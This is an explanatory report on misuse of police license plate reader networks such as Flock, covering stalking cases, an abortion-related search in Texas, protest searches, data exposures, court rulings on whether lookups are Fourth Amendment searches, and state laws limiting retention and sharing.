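Some officers ran searches for other people. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a wider list than the one on stalking, includes a San Jose officer fired for allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim for her abuser. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested an officer accused of looking up an undercover investigator's vehicle at a drug suspect's request. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, ran 10 searches for a co-worker who had no access.

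An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In a case like that, the log lists the searches under the colleague's name, so a reviewer who trusted it would first suspect the colleague.

### What the counts can show

By late 2026 the Institute for Justice had listed 90 stalking cases, more than three times its July count. Its wider database began on August 12 with more than 140 incidents, according to the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), and has since reached 279. That total also includes wrongful stops and cases where cities broke their own sharing rules, so it isn't a count of corrupt officers.

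Known cases of officers using the readers to stalk people tripled in four months because more people were looking for misuse. Over the summer, reporters were going through published logs, and more departments were auditing their own. Many of the newly listed searches are old. In Haines City, Florida, for example, an officer allegedly began looking up his estranged wife in September 2024, and the searches went on until June 2026.

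The institute says that most of the stalking cases came to light after victims complained, and only a few through internal investigations. Audits now seem to be catching more. According to the current list, audits helped expose at least six cases, and reporters who noticed something odd in the logs or contacted the department helped expose at least five. Most entries don't include how the case began. In Milwaukee, an internal affairs detective who was investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock now faces charges over his own searches for another person.

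Whether misuse is discovered also depends on where the officer works. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that 57 of the 170 incidents then in the database came from Georgia, home to about 3 percent of Americans. Flock started there, which may explain part of the gap, but misusing plate reader data is also a specific crime in Georgia, and state investigators pursue it. On July 21, 2026, police in Conyers asked the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026) to investigate a dispatch supervisor who appeared to have used Flock more than 30 times for private purposes, and she was in jail the next day.

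The sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, searched for his wife's vehicle more than 700 times in about ten weeks of 2025, according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle*. He said he was testing the system's reliability before a decision on the contract. Testing a plate reader on a familiar car is sensible, but it's hard to see why it would take ten searches a day. The state's attorney general concluded that he couldn't prove a crime and noted that Idaho has no separate offense of misusing a plate reader. The sheriff left office early. The institute lists him under stalking, though a count of criminal charges would leave him out.

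David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, told the Post that the cases were "an infinitesimally small number". Flock has 140,000 active users, so 46 cases would be about 1 user in 3,000, but that would be the rate of misuse only if somebody had checked every user. Calculating the rate requires the number of users whose searches somebody has properly reviewed. Flock could help by publishing how many users its audit tool has scanned, how many it flagged, and how many of those had misused the system.

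Until then, the known cases are a minimum, and probably an unrepresentative one, because heavy misuse is the easiest to find in a log. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, is accused of searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew, and a deputy in Indiana is accused of making more than 6,000 searches. A few searches with a vague reason attract much less attention. In Norfolk, Virginia, the institute found that three reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" as the reason for a search.

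The counts also can't show that Flock is more prone to misuse than its rivals, because Flock has most of the country's plate readers and its logs are the ones outsiders have been able to read. A Pennsylvania officer who pleaded guilty to stalking his wife had used a competitor's system. The institute lists the camera in a Bonner Springs, Kansas, case as Flock's, but the Post says the detective used ELSAG, a system made by Leonardo.

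### The abortion search in Johnson County, Texas

In May 2025 a sheriff's sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's national network for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff, Adam King, told reporters that his office was worried about her health and that "her family was worried that she was going to bleed to death". Flock said that deputies were looking for her as a missing person, that she was never under criminal investigation, and that coverage to the contrary was misleading.

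EFF later obtained the incident report and a sworn affidavit by the lead detective, which give a different account. The woman had taken abortion pills over two days in April. About two weeks later, her partner reported her to the sheriff's office. Deputies opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus", phrases that appear in both documents. They collected evidence her partner had gathered, including photographs and the envelope the pills came in. They also asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her, and learned that Texas law did not allow it.

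The sergeant ran his searches two and a half hours after the partner's call, under the case number of the death investigation. The first covered a week of reads from 17,684 cameras. The second covered a month of reads from 83,345 cameras on 6,809 networks, or about 20 times as many camera-days. It showed that her car had been in Dallas, which is in the same metropolitan area as Johnson County, so a search of local cameras might have been enough.

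A week later the woman came to the sheriff's office to report that her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head less than an hour after the abortion. Deputies assumed she wanted to give her side of the story, so they interviewed her about the abortion and read her text messages. Prosecutors later charged the partner over the assault.

The best evidence for the welfare account is the sergeant's own report. He wrote that deputies had told him about a large amount of blood, that the partner's story wasn't making sense, and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. He looked up her address and vehicle in a commercial database, then searched Flock for the plate to find out which city she might be in. Given what the partner was later accused of, the fear was reasonable. But the sergeant wrote the report on June 5, almost a month after the searches and nearly a week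 after they had become national news. He didn't explain why he had typed "had an abortion" as the reason. The lead detective, who was at the house, didn't mention any blood.

A separate report, which another sergeant drafted with Axon's AI software, adds to the evidence against the official account. According to 404 Media, it records that deputies at the scene discussed the legal implications and considered a possible civil lawsuit against the company that supplied the pill. None of the police reports mentions a worried family. Flock now stresses, correctly, that the sheriff's own paperwork says the woman could not be charged, but the deputies knew this because they had asked whether she could be.

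The sergeant may have been worried about her while his colleagues investigated the abortion. The sheriff's claim that she was at risk of bleeding to death is much harder to believe, since the abortion had happened more than two weeks before the call. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also reported that the timing undermined his account. The affidavit contradicts the claim that she was never under investigation.

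The public learned of the Texas search only because the sergeant had entered such a specific reason for it. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer is accused of using Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. According to the criminal complaint, he labeled his searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty. If the Texas sergeant had used the same label, anyone reading the logs in Illinois or Washington, where abortion is legal, would probably not have noticed the search.

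### Searches tied to protests

EFF collected 12 million log entries and found protest-related searches by more than 50 federal, state and local agencies. Nineteen of those agencies ran searches connected to the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration in June and October 2025. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 protest-related searches.

In some cases police were trying to protect the demonstrators. An officer in Wichita ran 22 searches after a tip that somebody planned to cause harm during protests, and an Arizona state officer was looking into a "rock threat". Other searches are hard to interpret. The sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, gave the reason "no kings" for three searches for a "work van", a "bus" and a "box truck". Deputies may have feared that somebody would drive into the crowd, or they may have wanted to know who was bringing people to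 the rally. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have searched 425 networks for any red vehicle on the road in a certain period. They may have had a suspect in a red car, but they didn't list a crime in the log entry.

The clearest examples of police following a particular group involve Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights organization that uses civil disobedience against factory farms. The California Highway Patrol logged dozens of searches for a "DXE Operation" on May 27, 2025, the day of the group's annual gathering in the state, which usually ends in a protest at an undisclosed site. Police had some grounds to expect an offense, since the group's members have faced prosecution before, but they were tracking people on their way to a protest.

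EFF identified a few hundred protest searches among the 12 million, or fewer than 1 in 10,000. It could find only those whose reasons mentioned a protest or a related term. It estimates that about 20 percent of all the searches, roughly 2.4 million, had a vague reason such as "investigation" or "query", and any of these could also have been about protests.

Flock has also promoted its products for policing demonstrations. In a November webinar, an employee asked police to imagine managing a No Kings protest and showed how live video, traffic data and the response plan could appear on one screen. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* treats this as training police to surveil protesters. But much of the protest example was about ordinary crowd management, such as noticing when blocked traffic might lead to road rage. The employee showed how to identify people by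 name in a different example, about illegal street racing. Police could use the same software to identify people at a march, and the webinar apparently did little to separate crowd management from identifying individuals.

### Flock's staff and the open internet

In the Atlanta suburb of Dunwoody, a resident named Jason Hunyar requested the access logs for the city's Flock system. The logs showed that Flock sales employees had opened cameras in a children's gymnastics room, at a pool and at a playground, among other places. The gymnastics room and the pool belong to a Jewish community center, whose cameras were linked to the police system. In *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*, Hunyar accused the employees of spying on children.

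Flock rejects that description. According to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*, the company said that Dunwoody had joined a program in which selected employees could demonstrate products on the city's cameras, and that its staff were doing their jobs. The published logs contain no evidence of a worse motive than selling software. But the company's website said that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage", which was untrue in Dunwoody. The city's permission also doesn't establish that the community center consented. A center that connects its cameras so that police can respond to an attack hasn't obviously agreed to appear in sales pitches to other police departments.

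The city's own security audit had covered the same logs and found no issues, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*. If the auditors were checking for unauthorized access, they would have found none, because the access was authorized. Flock has since stopped using Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations and says it will train employees to choose more public places, such as store parking lots. The city renewed its contract with Flock.

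In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor video cameras were streaming to the open internet without a password. Anyone who found the streams could watch live or download a month of recordings. Benn Jordan, a YouTuber, discovered them and examined them with the security researcher Jon Gaines. A reporter confirmed the finding by standing in front of a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself on his phone. Other cameras showed children on swings and a man rollerblading along a path in Georgia. One camera zoomed in on the man, and another picked him up minutes later.

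These 60 cameras were for filming people, not reading plates, and were few compared with Flock's 120,000 cameras. Jordan still identified specific people from the footage. The OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025), an entry in its register of AI incidents, classifies the exposure as actual harm, not just a risk. It is unclear how many strangers watched before the researchers did, and anyone who watched without logging in left no username for an auditor to find.

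In May 2026 a Colorado activist group, the NoCo Privacy Coalition, noticed that ordinary search engines were showing parts of police license plate searches. 404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops' License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing* reports that the results included officers' reasons for searching and sometimes the plates, and that Flock confirmed the exposure. The leak came from Flock itself, whereas earlier leaks of searched plates had come from police departments that failed to redact their logs. It happened five months after Flock had removed plates from the logs it gives to other cities' police.

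## What courts have ruled

American police usually look through plate reads without a warrant. Most courts have allowed this, reasoning that it isn't a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended the protection of phone location records in *Chatrie v. United States*, and judges have since disagreed about whether its reasoning covers plate readers.

### What counts as a search

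The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police normally need a warrant before they search. To get one, they have to persuade a judge that they have probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime, and specify what they will search. If what they do isn't a search, the amendment doesn't limit it. An officer could then look up a car out of curiosity without violating the Constitution, though state law or department policy might forbid it.

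The legal meaning of "search" is narrower than the everyday one. Since the 1960s, courts have mostly asked whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. A detective who types a plate number into a database conducts a Fourth Amendment search only if the driver could reasonably expect the results to stay private.

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used it to help follow a car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a search, because anyone on the road could have seen where the car went. But the justices left open whether a different rule might apply to "dragnet type law enforcement practices".

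In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police tracked a man's Jeep for 28 days with a GPS device. The majority called this a search because officers had attached the device to the car. Flock Safety emphasizes that point because its cameras read plates without touching the car. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions suggesting that long-term GPS tracking could violate a driver's privacy even without physical contact.

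A lower court in the same case had relied on what was later called the *mosaic theory*, the idea that many observations, each harmless alone, can together amount to a search. A stranger might see one of a driver's trips, but nobody would see a whole month of them, and a month reveals far more than any single trip. The theory fits pooled reads well, but no court has established how many observations amount to a search, so an officer can't tell in advance which lookup will need a warrant.

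*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied similar reasoning to phones. The government had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Supreme Court ruled that getting seven or more days of such records was a search, even though a phone company held them. It said it wasn't questioning conventional tools such as security cameras, so both sides in plate reader cases now cite *Carpenter*.

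In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states, ruled on the police's use of planes to photograph most of Baltimore. The planes flew only during the day, and people appeared only as dots in the images. The judges still held, 8 to 7, that police conducted a search when they used the stored images, because police could trace people's movements over many days and identify them.

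Massachusetts's highest court considered plate readers in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). Police had used cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod to track a suspected drug dealer's crossings. The court ruled that this was not a search because the cameras revealed too little about his movements, but said that tracking someone through a network with enough cameras in enough places would be.

### Norfolk's 176 cameras

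Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 Flock cameras and keeps each plate read for 21 days. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city in 2024 with the help of the Institute for Justice. According to their court filings, the cameras recorded Schmidt's car 526 times and Arrington's 849 times between mid-February and early July 2025. At those rates, police could have retrieved about 80 reads of Schmidt's car and 130 of Arrington's at any given time.

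Judge Mark Davis let the case go forward in 2025 but ruled for the city on January 27, 2026. He concluded that the cameras did not "blanket" Norfolk the way the cell towers in *Carpenter* covered their area, and that police could not use them to reconstruct all of either driver's movements. He also warned that the answer could change as the network grows. Parsi criticizes the ruling in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, written for the privacy group Secure Justice.

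Gaps in the record can't settle the question by themselves, since the Baltimore planes left a gap every night. Davis could still distinguish the two systems, because a plane followed a car for as long as it stayed in view, while a plate reader captures it only as it passes. But that difference matters little for finding out where a driver works, which takes only a few reads a day.

The warning about growth is also hard to apply. Norfolk's 176 cameras are among 614 in Hampton Roads, and drivers in the region regularly cross city lines. If judges count only the cameras that one city owns, ten neighboring cities could each stay below the limit while their police search one another's plate reads.

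### Two hours of phone records

Five months after the Norfolk ruling, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. Police in Virginia had no suspect in the May 2019 robbery of a credit union and obtained a *geofence warrant*, which ordered Google to find every phone in its location database that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them records for 19 devices without names. Police then asked for more data about fewer devices and got three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

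The database came from Location History, an opt-in feature that could locate a phone to within about 20 meters every two minutes. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that police obtained about two hours of Chatrie's location data. The justices held, 6 to 3, that obtaining those records was a search.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected two of the government's arguments. The government said two hours was too short to matter. Kagan answered that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that the amendment's protection doesn't begin only when police go too far. She wrote, "Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies."

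The government also relied on the *third-party doctrine*, an older rule that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan replied that people carry smartphones to use what is on them and that they don't give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms.

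Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but treated the location records as Chatrie's own "papers and effects", like a diary that Google kept for him. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had agreed to share his location and that the records covered a short visit to a public place. He also thought the ruling would make no difference to Chatrie, since courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant later found defective.

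The Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid, and that question has gone back to the Fourth Circuit. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have argued there that the warrant was too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

### Whether a car is like a phone

One argument for extending *Chatrie* to license plate readers is that if obtaining two hours of location records can be a search, a city can no longer defend its cameras just by saying that they record a driver only occasionally. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the defense lawyers' association that litigated the case, notes that a time limit offers little protection when police can choose which hours to examine. It also argues that if people have a right to privacy inside a private place, their trips to and from it deserve protection too.

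Drivers also have less choice than Chatrie, who could have turned off Location History or left his phone at home. Coin Center's *Flock is different* points out that the law requires drivers to display a plate, so they can't opt out of the cameras in the same way. The third-party doctrine also fits plate readers badly, because a driver who passes a camera hasn't handed anything to Flock.

On the other side, states require plates so that police and others can identify cars on the road, which makes it hard to claim privacy in a plate number. People also carry phones into bedrooms, clinics and churches, while plate readers record cars on public streets, and the decision in *Knotts* rested on the car being on public streets. Kagan's opinion relied heavily on how precise and frequent Google's records were. A phone located every two minutes can produce 60 points in two hours, more than many cars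 leave on a plate reader network in a week.

The public-street argument is somewhat weaker now, because phones travel on public streets too and the Court has protected their records anyway. But *Chatrie*'s reasoning could also hurt drivers who challenge plate readers, even though its result favors them. The mosaic theory depends on a threshold, because it holds that one read is harmless but a month of reads may not be. Kagan refused to draw such a line for phones. If judges took the same approach to plate reads, they would have to treat either a single photograph of a car as a search or a month of photographs as no search at all. Few judges would require a warrant for one photograph of a passing car, so courts might rule that a month of photographs doesn't require one either.

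### The split among judges

Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), by the law professor Orin Kerr, discusses the first ruling he knew of on Flock cameras after *Chatrie*. In *United States v. Riley*, police investigating two kidnappings checked the cameras of two California cities and obtained four photographs of the defendant's cars from each city. In September 2026, the court ruled that this wasn't a search. Police could infer some of the defendant's path from the photographs, but they couldn't reconstruct all of it or learn about his family, politics or religion.

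The next month, Judge Sara Hill of the federal court in northern Oklahoma reached the opposite result in *United States v. Kyle*. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County sheriff's deputy, noticed that Melisa Kyle's car had California plates. He looked up the plate and found more than 50 reads from several states over about a month. He then stopped the car, asked Kyle where she had been, and found a large amount of methamphetamine.

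Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Alaniz entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the lookup, though he hadn't seen a violation at that point. Smalley writes in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (2026) that Alaniz had already seen the car change lanes without signaling. Either way, Hill found that Alaniz's only basis for looking up the car was its California plate.

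The government relied on *Knotts*. Hill answered that a "rudimentary beeper" helped police follow one car they already suspected, whereas plate readers record everyone and let police search past movements. She accepted that plate reads are less precise than phone records, but wrote that cameras become "constitutionally problematic" when police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period of time". She barred prosecutors from using the evidence.

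MacLean and Zwillinger caution in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that Hill's reasoning depended on what this lookup returned. A shorter history from fewer cameras might not count as a search, even in her court. Hill also found that Alaniz had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop, which was a separate reason to exclude evidence. If the government appeals, the higher court could therefore uphold her decision without addressing plate readers.

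In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow her. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sexual activity, had asked him to exclude evidence from Flock's database. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis considered each read a snapshot of a car on a public road. He also objected to Hill's prediction that the cameras could come to resemble a fleet of drones over a city, writing that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities".

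Lewis was right that a judge should rule on the network as it is, but this doesn't rebut most of Hill's opinion, because the 50 reads of Kyle's car already existed. Lewis's stronger point is that the cameras collect nothing about a person who doesn't drive past one, whereas a phone keeps reporting its position wherever it goes.

Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state rulings show that plate readers are unconstitutional. *Reason* describes the record as almost uniformly favorable to police. Most decisions fit *Reason*'s description. Even Hill acknowledged that "nearly every court" had disagreed with her, though most of those courts ruled before *Chatrie*. The day after her decision, a California judge dismissed a suit claiming that San Jose's cameras violate the state constitution.

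State constitutions may still give drivers another way to challenge license plate readers, because a state's courts can read their own constitution as protecting more privacy than the federal one. The Kansas Justice Institute is trying this in Wichita, according to *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* (Harper, 2026).

### The Illinois appeal

Only appeals courts or the Supreme Court can resolve the split. On December 7, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled for the Illinois State Police against two drivers who had challenged the state's expressway cameras as "a system of dragnet surveillance". In *Scholl v. Illinois State Police*, Brennan (2026) wrote for the three judges that the state's use of the cameras was not an unconstitutional search "as alleged here".

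According to the drivers' complaint, the system had 427 cameras in May 2024 and had made 141.6 million reads in the previous month, or about 11,000 per camera per day. Police delete reads after 90 days, so at that pace they would hold about 425 million at once. The reads go into LEARN, the national police database that Motorola Solutions got when it bought Vigilant.

Other facts made the case weaker than a challenge to Flock might be. The complaint described cameras that record only plates, not the appearance of cars or people. Illinois law lets police retrieve the pictures only for certain purposes, such as highway safety or investigating carjackings, car thefts and violent felonies. The drivers had also turned down a chance to add facts to their complaint.

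The lower court had allowed the drivers to challenge only the collection of reads, not police lookups of those reads. The Seventh Circuit's ruling therefore doesn't necessarily decide a case like Kyle's, in which an officer looked up a month of one driver's reads. To challenge a lookup, drivers would presumably have to show that police had looked up their cars, which few can do. Kyle could challenge the lookup of her car because she faced charges. On Flock's network, it has become harder for anyone else to find out whether police looked up their car, because the company removed plates from the logs it gives to other cities.

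More appellate rulings are likely. The Norfolk case was still before the Fourth Circuit in October, and no decision had appeared by early December. The Fifth Circuit has a plate reader case, *United States v. Brownlee*. In July, the Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Lewis in Alabama, heard arguments in another. In November, EFF and the ACLU filed a brief in *United States v. Sturdivant*, asking the Sixth Circuit to require a warrant for plate reader searches (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

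### Whether the pictures are public records

Courts have also considered who besides the police can see the reads. In Washington State, Jose Rodriguez asked police departments for the pictures their Flock cameras had taken during a short period. Two cities, Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley, asked a court to declare that they didn't have to release the pictures. They argued that the pictures were stored on Flock's servers and became public records only when an officer downloaded them.

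In November 2025, Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski of Skagit County Superior Court ruled against the cities, finding that the pictures were public records even while a company stored them, because the cameras served a government purpose. Rodriguez still didn't get the pictures he wanted, because Flock's system had already deleted them. The decision came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges.

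The ruling is consistent with Flock's claim that its customers own their data. A city that treats the pictures as its own when it searches them can't easily deny owning them when a resident asks for a copy. But if anyone can request an hour of pictures, an abusive husband could use them to find out whether his wife drove past a particular camera.

In 2017, California's Supreme Court ruled on a request by the ACLU and EFF for a week of license plate reads from the Los Angeles police and the county sheriff. The justices rejected the agencies' claim that the reads were exempt as records of investigations, because the cameras scan every car, whether or not anyone suspects the driver. But they also found that releasing the raw reads would endanger drivers' privacy, and sent the case back to consider whether the agencies could release them in a redacted or anonymized form.

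That finding is hard to reconcile with the argument that reads reveal too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. A week of reads reveals as much to a detective as it would to a journalist who got it from the agency. Police are more accountable than the public, which may justify giving them easier access, but that doesn't show the reads are harmless.

### Which test could handle AI search

Most of the rulings turn on how much location data police had about one person. The amounts don't line up neatly with the results:

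| Case | Location data | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | 127 days of phone records, about 101 points a day | Yes |
| *Schmidt* (January 2026) | About 80 reads of one plaintiff's car and 130 of the other's in 21 days | No |
| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Two hours of phone locations, up to one every two minutes | Yes |
| *Riley* (September 2026) | Four photographs from each of two cities | No |
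| *Kyle* (October 2026) | More than 50 reads in about a month, in several states | Yes |

Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt more than twice as often as the cameras in Kyle's case recorded her, yet only Kyle won. Kyle's reads came from several states, an officer had retrieved them, and *Chatrie* came between the two decisions. These differences help explain the outcomes, but a police department couldn't use the cases to work out how many reads an officer may retrieve without a warrant.

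AI search makes counting reads even less useful. In the earlier example, the search for vehicles that had visited at least three shops returned 610 cars. With three reads of each, the officer would receive 1,830 reads, far more than Alaniz got about Kyle. But Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so each driver can challenge only their own three reads, fewer than police obtained from either city in *Riley*. If a court counted reads per driver, it would probably find that nobody had been searched.

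The *Riley* court thought it important that police couldn't reconstruct the defendant's complete path from eight photographs. If an AI system could reliably fill the gaps using the road network and the driver's past habits, the same photographs would reveal much more, and the number of photographs wouldn't reflect the difference.

A court could instead ask what the system enables police to do, as the Fourth Circuit did with Baltimore's planes. Under this test, judges could consider AI tools that link plate reads to names, relatives and arrest records. But they would have to evaluate the whole system, so a check for a stolen car might need a warrant because the same software can build a profile of its driver. Judges would also need evidence of what the software does, and companies keep much of that secret.

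Gorsuch's approach in *Chatrie* would probably help drivers least. Chatrie's phone recorded his own travels, so the record can plausibly be called his diary. But a driver would struggle to show that a plate read belongs to them, because it is a photograph that a city paid a company to take.

Under the simplest test, which *Chatrie* applies to phones, any access to the protected records is a search, however few the police obtain. A judge wouldn't have to count records. Under the Fourth Amendment, the judge would instead examine what police were asking for and whether they had good grounds for it. The Providence detectives could have told a judge that two people were dead and that the gunman had probably driven a gray Nissan with Florida plates. An officer who wanted a list of everyone who had visited three shops would have no crime to describe, and the judge should refuse the request.

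If courts applied this test to every lookup, local judges would have far too many to review properly. The Spokane County sheriff's staff alone ran more than 550 a day. Police can act without a warrant in an emergency, such as a search for an abducted child, but most lookups aren't emergencies. A court could reduce the burden by treating hotlist alerts separately, since an alert about a stolen car doesn't require police to look through anyone's past movements. It could also require warrants only for searches that start without a known vehicle, though a lookup of one plate can be unjustified too, as in *Kyle*.

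A warrant for an AI agent would also have to cover what the agent does after its first search. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a concurrence joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the search in *Chatrie* was unconstitutional because no court supervised its later steps. Police and Google decided which of the 19 devices to examine more closely and which to identify. An agent that finds the cars near a burglary, picks some of them and looks up their owners makes similar choices, possibly dozens of times. A judge who approved only the first step would let the software determine whose names police see. The Fourth Circuit may address this when it rules on Chatrie's warrant, so that decision could matter more for AI search than the Norfolk appeal.

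Courts enforce warrant rules mainly by excluding evidence from trials, which protects defendants but does little for drivers whom an officer looks up for private reasons. Michael Steffman, the Georgia police chief who looked up his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times, wasn't gathering evidence for a trial, so the threat of exclusion wouldn't have deterred him. A warrant rule could have stopped him only if the software had refused to run a lookup without a judge's approval.

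## State and federal limits on retention, sharing and use

A legislature can restrict license plate readers without deciding whether a lookup is a search under the Fourth Amendment. It can also set a deadline for deleting plate reads or require a company to change its software. The table compares the main laws in five states.

| State and law | How long police may keep reads | Who else may receive them | Permitted uses | Audits | Penalties |
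|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (2015) | No general limit | Other California public agencies | Those in each agency's own policy | Periodic | Lawsuits, with damages of at least $2,500 |
| Illinois (in force 2024) | No general limit | Other states' police, after a written promise | No sharing to enforce abortion or immigration laws | None required | None specified |
| Virginia (2025) | 21 days | Other Virginia police | State and local crimes, missing people, trafficking, warrants, stolen cars and plates | Every 30 days | Misdemeanor; evidence excluded |
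| Washington (2026) | 21 days | Other authorized Washington agencies | Felonies, gross misdemeanors, missing people, warrants, stolen cars | Yearly | Gross misdemeanor; lawsuits; some evidence excluded |
| Kentucky (2026) | 90 days, with a broad exception | Police, insurers, lenders | Law enforcement and several other purposes | Every 90 days | Fine of up to $2,000, up to a year in jail, or both |

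### How long police may keep reads

State retention limits have ranged from three minutes in New Hampshire to five years in Alabama, according to the Royal Examiner. Three minutes is enough to check a plate against a hotlist but leaves police almost no history to search. If cameras record a driver four times a day, police could search 84 reads of that driver's plate under the 21-day limits in Virginia and Washington, 360 under Kentucky's 90-day limit, and about 7,300 under Alabama's five-year limit.

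Virginia and Washington let police keep reads longer when they need them as evidence. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* also requires police to destroy all other reads so that neither the police nor the company can recover them. The clause in Los Angeles's contract under which Flock keeps data for five years would therefore be illegal in Virginia.

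Kentucky's 90-day retention limit may be much weaker than it looks. *An Act relating to privacy protection* exempts reads kept for a lawful purpose listed elsewhere in the law, including law enforcement. A police department could argue that it keeps every read for law enforcement, so its own retention policy applies instead.

A court might reject that argument, because the law has a separate exception for evidence in criminal investigations, which would be pointless if police could keep everything. The bill's history also suggests that legislators intended something narrower. According to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 58* (2026), the official summary of the bill and its amendments, the Senate added provisions on keeping data for toll collection and commercial vehicles. But the text is vague enough that police departments could reasonably disagree about what it requires.

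### Who may receive them

California's law lets a public agency share reads only with another public agency, which it defines as the state, its cities and counties, and their departments. That definition does not include police in Texas or federal agents. Illinois allows sharing across state lines, but the other agency must first promise in writing not to use the reads to enforce laws against abortion or to investigate people over their immigration status.

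The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) puts duties on the supplier as well as the police. The supplier must set its software so that sharing with unauthorized agencies is off by default. It also must not change sharing permissions through a software update "without the knowledge or explicit consent" of the agency. This addresses the risk that a supplier could change its sharing categories after a city has signed a contract. However, the word "or" leaves some doubt about whether telling the agency is enough.

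Washington State also makes it harder for police to avoid the limits by using cameras they don't own. The law covers any agency that accesses a plate reader system, even one that owns no cameras, and police need a warrant to obtain reads from a private company. Flock doubts that the state can stop a business from voluntarily sharing its reads with them.

Kentucky lets insurers obtain license plate reads to investigate fraud, and lenders obtain them to repossess cars or check the information in loan applications. *The Supreme Court has a message for Kentucky on surveillance* (Brown and Canon, 2026) calls this "a channel built into the statute". Part of this channel probably just keeps an existing business legal, since the law also covers private cameras, such as those that repossession agents use. But the law doesn't distinguish private reads from police reads, so police could apparently give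 a lender reads they collected to solve crimes. From 2027, lenders must notify loan applicants, but a line in the privacy statement on the lender's website is enough.

### What police may search for

Virginia police may search plate reader data when they reasonably suspect that somebody has broken a state or local criminal law. Immigration enforcement is a federal matter, so it isn't a permitted purpose. Washington requires the offense to be at least a gross misdemeanor and bans immigration searches outright. Kentucky's definition of law enforcement includes "ensuring compliance with local, state, or federal law", which seems broad enough to cover immigration searches.

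Virginia and Washington both forbid using the readers to track people for lawful speech. Washington also bans collecting reads at or immediately around schools, courts, places of worship, food banks and certain clinics. This protects people better than a rule about searches, because police can't misuse reads that were never collected. But the ban covers little more than the building and its parking lot, and a camera at the nearest junction could still record most visitors.

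The laws fit a search for a known car better than they fit the newer AI searches. In Washington, the officer has to decide that a plate number or "vehicle characteristics" are relevant to investigating a vehicle that is, for example, stolen or involved in a serious crime. A roof rack is clearly a vehicle characteristic, but having visited three shops in three days probably isn't. A search for that kind of pattern might therefore be illegal, though the legislature doesn't appear to have considered the question. Virginia's definition of a search covers any data an officer can enter, including times and places, so it applies to pattern searches. An officer can't run one without a suspected crime, but an officer investigating a single theft probably could, however many innocent drivers the results included.

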